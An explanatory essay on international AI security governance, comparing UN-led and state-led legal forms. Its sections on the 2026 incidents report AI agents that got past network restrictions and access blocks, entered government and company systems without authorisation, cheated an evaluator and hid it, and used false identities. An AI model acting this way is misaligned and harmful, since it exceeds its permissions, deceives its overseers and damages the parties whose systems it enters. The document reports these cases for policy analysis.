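# Who should make international rules for AI security: the United Nations or groups of states

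## What states are trying to govern, and the legal forms open to them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people in almost every country use them. AI security governance is the set of rules and institutions for preventing severe cross-border harm from AI, whether through misuse, accidents, loss of control or military use. It does not cover other government concerns about AI, such as jobs, privacy and copyright.

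Governments disagree about where to make international rules for AI security and whether those rules should be binding. Some want a treaty or an oversight body under the United Nations. Others prefer organisations founded by a single state, declarations among willing states, or direct deals between the United States and China. The dispute was marginal until recently. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 annual leaders' speeches to the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

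### The risks that governments name

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had raised similar concerns in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They wrote that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve foundational problems in synthetic biology, and that attackers might use them to scan software for weaknesses. All these risks involve people using AI to cause harm intentionally.

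Loss of control, which needs no such person, occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. AI agents have made the problem more pressing. They can plan tasks, use digital tools and write software with little or no human oversight (UN News, 2026).

States discuss military uses of AI largely in separate talks. The UN's expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers only the non-military domain, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence but make no rules. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that nobody can guarantee that increasingly capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks,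 warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

Ho and colleagues gave two reasons not to leave AI regulation to each government alone. First, people can use a model from another country, and the effects of an accident or attack cross borders too, so a state with excellent rules may still fail to protect its own population. Second, AI brings geopolitical advantage, which gives each state a motive to regulate less than it otherwise would. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the Scientific Panel.

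The argument establishes that some coordination is needed, but not that it requires a new institution. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), sets out the alternatives to creating one. A state that hosts the leading companies, or controls the supply of chips, can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad. Lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, and existing organisations can widen their mandates.

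### The incidents of summer 2026

Loss of control over AI was only a forecast until two episodes made it a subject of diplomacy. The first involved OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts a large public repository of AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the episode using disclosures by both companies and an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo,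 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know of the break-in for several days.

Under the Scientific Panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous system if they cannot reliably steer it, limit what it does or shut it down. Whether this incident qualifies depends on how strictly "reliably" is read. People eventually stopped the activity, but they could not do so while they were unaware of it. The Panel warned that this success does not guarantee that people could stop agents that are more capable and better at hiding what they do. It gave no probability or date for a severe case.

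The second episode did much less damage but raised the international question more sharply. On 18 June an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine. It got around repeated blocks and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Prime Minister of Australia, Anthony Albanese, gave this account in *Press conference* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and that the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

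The Australian government was angry about how OpenAI notified it. OpenAI first told it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency that runs the portal then took five days to alert the national cyber security centre, and its minister heard only at the end of that week, so the company was not responsible for all of the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four agencies its models had accessed in June. Days later, it disclosed an intrusion at another agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

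Not everyone accepts loss of control as the right description. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Scientific Panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They argued that it was a failure of corporate oversight, for which tried and tested liability law exists. The cause affects who should make the rules. National courts and regulators can handle most cases if the only problem is a careless company. But if current training methods tend to produce such conduct, it could happen at any developer in any country, and no single regulator has authority over them all.

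The two sides are closer than the critics' title implies. The Scientific Panel itself wrote that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity, though it considered the fault in training the more serious concern. On either diagnosis, the Australian case leaves a gap. A test inside an American company ended up in a foreign government's server, and the news was passed on through a public mailbox.

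### Six legal forms

A government that wants an international response can choose among instruments that differ in who must agree and in what follows legally.

| Form | Who must agree | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the UN members voting, or two thirds on important questions | A recommendation to states |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member voting against | Can bind every UN member |
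| Treaty | Each state that ratifies it | Binds those states only |
| Political declaration | Each state that endorses it | No legal duty |
| Intergovernmental organisation | The states that join | Depends on the powers its founding document grants |
| Bilateral arrangement | Two states | Binding if they conclude a treaty, otherwise political |

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *The Concept of Legalization* that the General Assembly has no formal legislative power. Its declarations can still shape what states do and expect of one another over time, and so lead to customary law or a later treaty. The Assembly can also create UN bodies. In August 2025 it set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states.

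The Security Council has more legal power but can use it in fewer cases. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions, and once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose measures on all of them. It has used this power to make general rules. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. France's argument about dual-use expertise therefore mattered legally as well as rhetorically, because it placed frontier AI within the Council's remit. The Scientific Panel's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security did the same.

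China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any UN Security Council decision that is not procedural. China and the United States, where most frontier AI developers are based, can therefore each block a rule that would constrain their own companies. Calling a meeting is a procedural decision, so the Council can discuss a subject even if a veto would block any binding decision on it.

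A treaty avoids the veto but binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must comply even where their domestic law conflicts with the treaty, and they must make reparation if a breach injures another state. Some treaties, called framework conventions, settle principles and institutions first and leave detailed duties to later agreements. A political declaration gives an injured state no legal right to reparation. Abbott and colleagues used the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, as the standard case. Its parties specified that nobody could register it with the UN as an international agreement, to signal that it was not legally one. Governments could still criticize each other for ignoring it.

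Organisations vary even more. Maas and Villalobos distinguished between formal bodies with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that service a single treaty, and informal groups such as the G7 and G20. Some organisations are outside the UN, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which governments founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative. Bilateral arrangements range from the detailed US-Soviet arms control treaties to the narrow US-China deal on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation noted in its review of September's diplomacy.

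### "Binding" is a matter of degree

The choice is rarely the simple yes or no shown in the table. Abbott and colleagues proposed three dimensions along which any international arrangement can be more or less law-like. Obligation is the extent to which a rule binds the parties under international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule states what they must do. Delegation is how far they have given third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently of the other two.

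The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water was binding and quite precise, but delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise and not binding. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement is uncommon because it is binding and highly precise and also delegates substantial authority.

States have many ways to soften an obligation without removing it. The UN climate convention requires parties to limit emissions, but only after they have considered their own national priorities. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it alone decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Vague wording also softens an obligation, which is why precision matters so much in international law. A domestic court can decide what a loose standard such as "due care" means, but there is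 often no court with authority over a matter between states, so the governments bound by the rule interpret it themselves.

A precise declaration on AI can therefore be more useful for holding governments to account than a vague treaty, although treaties usually rank above declarations. If a treaty required states to "endeavour" to keep frontier AI under human control, it would be binding, but a breach would be very hard to prove. Critics could much more easily hold a government to a non-binding declaration that named a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers an agreed response.

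Arrangements can also become more legalised over time. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding convention that contained mostly general commitments. The Montreal Protocol added precise duties two years later, and states then added a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. The whaling regime's level of legalisation, by contrast, has stayed roughly constant. Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether more law is better. They deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalisation so that researchers could study separately whether legal form changes behaviour.

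### The jobs an institution could do

The legal form of an international body is a separate choice from its function. Ho and colleagues identified eight functions that such a body might perform, from safety research to control of inputs such as computing power. Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 published proposals into seven institutional models. The two lists overlap heavily. Five functions matter most for AI security.

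Assessing the science requires the least from states, because it needs no binding rule and the Scientific Panel already does it. The difficulties are politicisation and access to data, much of which companies hold. Setting standards requires agreement on what developers should do, and Ho and colleagues doubted that an international body could keep its standards up to date with the technology. Verification, meaning checks by others that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do, requires the most, because outsiders have to look inside companies and data centres that governments regard as strategic assets.

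Maas and Villalobos include emergency response as a model, but Ho and colleagues do not list it separately among their eight functions. The Australian episode makes it harder to leave out. A duty to notify a foreign government promptly, through a monitored channel, would be a modest commitment and would have addressed Albanese's main complaint. The last job, spreading access to AI, affects security as well as development. It can give states without frontier companies a reason to join a regime that restrains the technology, but it can also make dangerous capabilities more widely available.

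A state can want different bodies for different jobs. Support for a UN scientific panel commits no government to UN inspectors.

### What "UN-led" and "state-led" do and do not tell us

In this debate, "UN-led" describes a process that a UN organ starts or runs, with member states deciding under UN procedures. "State-led" describes one that governments start and run outside those organs, even where they cite the UN Charter. The labels are useful but overlap, because states also run the UN. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, points out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the United States produced the first General Assembly resolution on AI and China followed with its own. The Security Council took up frontier AI because France held the presidency that month and wanted it to. A standard that a few governments write among themselves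 can also come before the General Assembly later for endorsement.

Three questions therefore distinguish the proposals better than the name of the forum does. The first is who decides, which could be every UN member with an equal vote, five states with a veto, a founding government and those it invites, or two rival states negotiating with each other. The second is how binding the result is on each of the three dimensions, not just the first. The third is who checks compliance, which could be an international inspectorate, the other parties, national regulators, or the companies themselves.

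## The UN as a place for talks and shared evidence

Some argue that the UN should start modestly, by bringing governments together and giving them reliable evidence, and leave regulation for later. Every member state has a seat, but what they say there is not binding, and there are no inspections because there are no rules to check compliance with. The General Assembly has already created two bodies of this kind, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so the approach now has early results as well as arguments to support it.

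### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023, developed the plan. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), included recommendations for an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The group also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It did not recommend one at that stage, but wrote that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

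In the same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation. According to the United Nations' history of the Panel, they committed in the Compact to creating a scientific panel on AI and agreed to start a global dialogue. Working out the details took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

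The resolution's preamble excludes military AI from the scope of both the Panel and the Dialogue. Military and civilian uses are hard to separate in practice. The Panel can assess how well a commercial model finds weaknesses in software, but an army's use of the same model for the same purpose would presumably fall outside its mandate.

### How the Scientific Panel works

The Secretary-General publishes criteria for the Panel's 40 seats, issues an open call and recommends candidates to the General Assembly, which appoints members for three years. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender, and consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Member states can nominate people. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and keep doing so if appointed. UN employees are ineligible, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.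 The UN chose the first Panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a notice by the United Nations (2026).

Under the cap on nationality, the United States and China can hold no more than four of the 40 seats between them. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

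The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. "Non-prescriptive" means the Panel can report that a safeguard fails but cannot tell governments to require a better one. The co-chairs also answer to the General Assembly in plenary up to twice a year.

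In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow, but it makes the findings awkward for governments to dispute afterwards. Under Resolution 79/325, governments do not approve the AI Panel's text, so the Panel can publish faster and more freely, but governments can ignore it more easily.

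The resolution does not oblige any company or state to give the Panel data, and the UN Secretariat has to support the Panel "within existing resources". The Assembly encouraged states, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these are public. The Panel may therefore receive money from the AI industry, which it assesses.

### The first report and the first brief

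The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting. Its findings cover seven domains, starting with the science of AI. The United Nations says governments are making important decisions about AI based on evidence that changes quickly, often conflicts and does not necessarily reflect local conditions. The report is meant to ease this problem. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs called the report a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those with no AI developers of their own.

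The Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that pace, the tasks become roughly three to eight times as complex between one of the Panel's annual reports and the next. A yearly assessment can still describe how AI is developing and where safeguards fall short, but its account of what the best models can do will soon be out of date.

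The resolution provides thematic briefs as a remedy, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first to the Hugging Face breach. The Panel released an advance unedited version on 21 September, about ten weeks after the breach ended, so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's main week. The brief's analysis rests on three conditions that researchers had warned about for years: an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. Bengio said that all three had occurred together over the summer in a real system rather than a laboratory, and that researchers had observed misaligned goals on other occasions. The Panel also concluded that the problem for governments was shifting from AI models to AI agents, since an agent's local failure can spread across organisations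 and borders.

The brief stayed within the mandate. It reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and left governments to choose among them. A day later, AFP's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that the Panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI.

The Panel has made a respectable start on shared evidence. Within three months it had given every government the same account, critical of a leading American company, of a technically obscure incident. It could do so partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose it. The Panel would have no means of finding out about an incident if the companies involved disclosed nothing.

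### What happened in Geneva

The Global Dialogue is a much looser body that meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN events, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of the seven subjects the Assembly gave it. The others include gaps in national capacity, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

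Expectations for the first session were fairly high. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair, presented it beforehand as a universal forum, and that it was meant to produce tangible results. Six months of consultations brought in more than 1,500 written submissions.

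The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count, most of the UN's 193 member states attended.

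The programme had four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. López and her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
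- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and institutions, and the UN is well placed to bring them together because every state belongs to it.

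Three of these match themes on the programme, but the safety theme has no clear match. The fourth point comes closest, though it concerns cooperation in general, not what a developer of frontier AI should do. None of the four mentions loss of control, capability thresholds or a duty to report incidents. This is not very surprising, because the pressing problem for most delegations was having too little AI. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) noted.

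The Geneva talks did not set a standard, create a body or commit any government to anything, and the General Assembly had not asked them to make decisions. The summary records what two ambassadors observed, and the delegations did not negotiate its text.

The timing was also unlucky. France's foreign minister dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 9–13 July, so it began two days after the delegates had finished. The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which leaves almost ten months after the most serious AI incident to date with no planned session of the only UN forum on AI open to every state.

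### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council can meet at any time, and the Assembly's exclusion of military matters does not apply to it. Its members had been discussing AI for three years. Britain chaired the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China said there that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second in December 2024, and South Korea planned a high-level briefing during its presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members also hosted informal Arria-formula meetings on subjects such as AI and disinformation.

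These meetings did not settle whether the Council should have a role in governing AI. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep following AI's implications for the Council's mandate, but took no position on governance. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, attributed the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should play any role in governance.

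France went further in September 2026, when it held the Council's presidency. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He pointed to the Hugging Face breach and to a second group of incidents, in which several versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation and tried to release malicious code using false identities. In both cases the models should have had no internet access, and both companies had already promised to secure their models better. Barrot concluded that models acting outside their designers' limits were a real threat, serious enough for the Council to consider. He added that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every incident.

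This reasoning supports a discussion better than a binding measure. The UN Charter lets the Council look into any situation that might lead to international friction, which easily covers an American company's agents breaking into a Franco-American company or an Australian government server. To impose measures on states, however, the Council would first have to find a threat to the peace, and none of the known breaches did damage on that scale. Such a finding would have to rest on what more capable agents might do, or on France's separate argument about biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

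Four people from outside government briefed the Council on 23 September: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each wanted.

Bengio named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. The Panel that Bengio co-chairs is not allowed to make prescriptions such as licensing. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so he was free to argue for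 it, but a government that opposes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the Panel's reports as advocacy.

Altman said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems to let states check each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.

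Delangue, whose company had been the victim, had a different emphasis. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He suggested that companies might have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and he argued for wider use of open-source tools. Wider use would suit his company, which hosts such tools, just as common standards could spare OpenAI and Anthropic from differing national rules.

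Despite their differences, the four agreed that information about incidents should be shared more widely and quickly. Incident reporting does not require agreement on how dangerous AI will become, and it would have helped Australia in June. It is the most plausible first practical result of the UN's talks.

The governments at the meeting disagreed much more. Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected new structures of global governance. China's ambassador called for equal weight on development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to determine its own controls and any dialogue to be limited to governments and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

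A briefing puts testimony and national positions on the record but obliges nobody to act on them. Neither Xinhua nor Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that the Council adopted any measure. The United States and Russia both spoke against international control, and either could veto a draft resolution that turned the experts' requests into obligations.

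### Why talk before regulating

The first argument for starting with talks and shared evidence is that governments do not yet agree on what they would be regulating. Some see loss of control as a security threat, others see it as carelessness by a few companies, and many worry more about being left without the technology. A treaty drafted now would have to use vague wording to hide these differences. Shared evidence could narrow them first, and governments are more likely to trust it if it comes from a panel that neither the leading companies nor the two leading AI powers control. A ministry without its own AI experts has few other sources of advice that have no stake in the answer.

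The UN's universal membership strengthens the case for holding talks and sharing evidence there, because an agent can break into a network in any country, and any country may one day host a developer. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits is that it combines universality with political legitimacy, with all countries on formally equal terms. Developing countries have reason to want equal terms, since rules written mainly in rich countries may not reflect their needs. At the Security Council's debate in September 2025, many of them feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center.

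Taking part also requires little of governments. They need no ratification vote, accept no inspectors and give up no freedom of action. This helps to explain why resolution 79/325 passed without a vote, even though several of the states that let it through oppose international control of AI. The 163 delegations in Geneva showed that governments want to take part in the talks, but because attending commits them to so little, it is weak evidence that they would accept a rule.

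Critics reply that a forum with no mandate to negotiate will produce little beyond summaries. The first year partly supports them. After six months of consultations and two days of meetings, the Dialogue's main product was a document in which the co-chairs endorsed cooperation and the UN's role in it. Many participants were dissatisfied for a related reason. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session it co-hosted in Geneva straight afterwards for civil society, academics, industry and international organisations. According to the report, the discussion groups agreed that multilateral AI governance has created platforms for exchange, but that it remains unclear how anyone's contribution shapes the outcome.

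De Mooij concedes that the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it hard for countries to get beyond the lowest common denominator. He singles out the protection of children as a recurring theme in Geneva. That cause is worthwhile but not closely related to frontier AI security, and a consensus forum could easily spend years on such subjects because nobody disagrees about them.

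Those who defend the talks see them as groundwork, and they can cite the resolution in support. It requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution still gives no mandate to write rules, but it does require governments to settle on a shared position, which nobody asked them to do in Geneva. According to de Mooij, the months before May will decide whether broad participation can become common political understanding.

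Climate policy offers a precedent that supports both sides. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, so shared evidence can lead to a treaty within two years. But the General Assembly had also set up a committee in December 1990 with an explicit mandate to negotiate a convention. Resolution 79/325 contains no such mandate for AI.

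## The case for binding rules made through the UN

Several governments and the Secretary-General want the UN to move from discussing AI to making rules for it. A treaty is the most plausible way to make those rules binding, since the United States or China could veto a Security Council measure. But the requests so far are more tentative than the headlines about them, and some do not mention a treaty.

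### What Türkiye, Singapore and Guterres asked for

Most leaders' speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, but Türkiye and Singapore went further and named a legal instrument.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said on 22 September that a common international legal framework for AI was long overdue. He also wanted faster work on an "International AI Convention" (Haberler, *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı*, 2026). It is unclear which work he meant, because no UN body had a mandate to draft such a convention. The Council of Europe, to which Türkiye belongs, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but that treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

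Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states must "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He stopped short of proposing a treaty, although *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) and other news reports described his remarks as a proposal. At the Asia Society in New York the day before, he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", and pointed to the agreements on climate and the law of the sea, according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

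Balakrishnan said that the world "may also need" a body to set common technical standards for AI. He gave as examples the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which manages global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Although the IAEA is best known for its inspectors, he cited it for its standards and did not call for AI inspections. He was firmer that safeguards should provide rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought it was too late to halt development. In the same week, Singapore also joined a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models, so it is not relying on the UN alone.

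Guterres expanded his request in stages. On 16 September he wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, with a wider summit later, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). Six days later he asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. On 23 November he added a deadline, asking states to develop the framework "within the next year" and to make it "globally inclusive and principles-based", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

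The UN Secretary-General listed six elements of a global AI safety framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026): shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rest. At the same press conference, he said the first step was only to "begin discussions".

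None of this commits anyone to a treaty. A framework can be a treaty, as a framework convention is, or a set of voluntary guidelines, like the *AI Risk Management Framework* that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. Guterres has been much more explicit about weapons that select and kill people without human involvement, which he said should be "prohibited by international law" (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). He probably chose softer words for frontier AI deliberately, since they let governments that oppose a treaty join the talks. He also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of his one-year deadline falls to a successor whom states had not yet chosen when he set it.

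### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres set the deadline in Bridgetown, Barbados, at a one-day summit on AI safety that the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026).

The summit also issued its own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which is separate from the appeal Guterres described as "a call from Bridgetown". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says the document urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, and regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that every country has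 a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne took this as a sign that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian declaration.

The call to action is not legally binding and was mainly a request for money and equipment, but it shows what many developing countries would expect in return for supporting security rules.

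### How a framework convention comes about

A framework convention made at the UN usually goes through seven steps.

1. **Mandate.** A group of states drafts a resolution to open negotiations, and the General Assembly adopts it. The resolution sets the subject, the timetable and sometimes the voting rules. No state has a veto.
2. **Negotiating committee.** Every UN member can send a delegation. The chair circulates a first draft, and delegations put square brackets around the words they dispute.
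3. **Text.** The committee removes the brackets, by consensus if it can, and the Assembly or a special conference adopts the result.
4. **Signature.** A government signs to show that it intends to join. It must then avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's rules do not yet bind it.
5. **Ratification.** Each state gives its final consent after following its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting.
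6. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and only for them. The text itself says how many are enough.
7. **Protocols.** The parties meet regularly and negotiate further treaties with more specific duties. States have to ratify each protocol separately.

The High Seas Treaty is a recent example of how long UN treaty-making can take. The General Assembly convened a conference on the treaty in December 2017, after more than a decade of preliminary discussion, and delegates adopted the text in June 2023. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* noted that the treaty passed the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Rena Lee, a Singaporean, presided over the talks, so Singapore, which is interested in a convention on AI, already has some experience of making one on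 another subject.

### Ozone took seven years and climate took fourteen

Diplomats usually cite the ozone and climate treaties as models. Both began with a framework convention under the UN, but binding limits on greenhouse gases took about twice as long to come into force as those on ozone-destroying chemicals.

| Stage | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to negotiate | 1981, from the UN Environment Programme | December 1990, from the General Assembly |
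| Convention adopted | March 1985, about four years later | May 1992, 17 months later |
| Convention in force | September 1988, three and a half years after adoption | March 1994, 22 months after adoption |
| First protocol adopted | Montreal, September 1987, two and a half years after the convention | Kyoto, December 1997, five and a half years after the convention |
| First protocol in force | January 1989, 15 months after adoption | February 2005, seven years after adoption |
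| Mandate to binding limits in force | More than seven years | More than 14 years |

Climate negotiators finished their convention much faster than ozone negotiators did, but then lost time over the Kyoto Protocol. It set emission limits for industrialised countries only, and the US Senate had objected to such a deal before the text was written. To take effect, the protocol also needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late 2004.

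The Paris Agreement of December 2015 entered into force in less than 11 months, partly because it lets each party set its own national target and imposes no legal duty to meet it. Parties must still submit their targets and report on progress.

Ozone negotiators had several advantages. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after states adopted the Vienna Convention, a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were expected. States adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the convention took effect.

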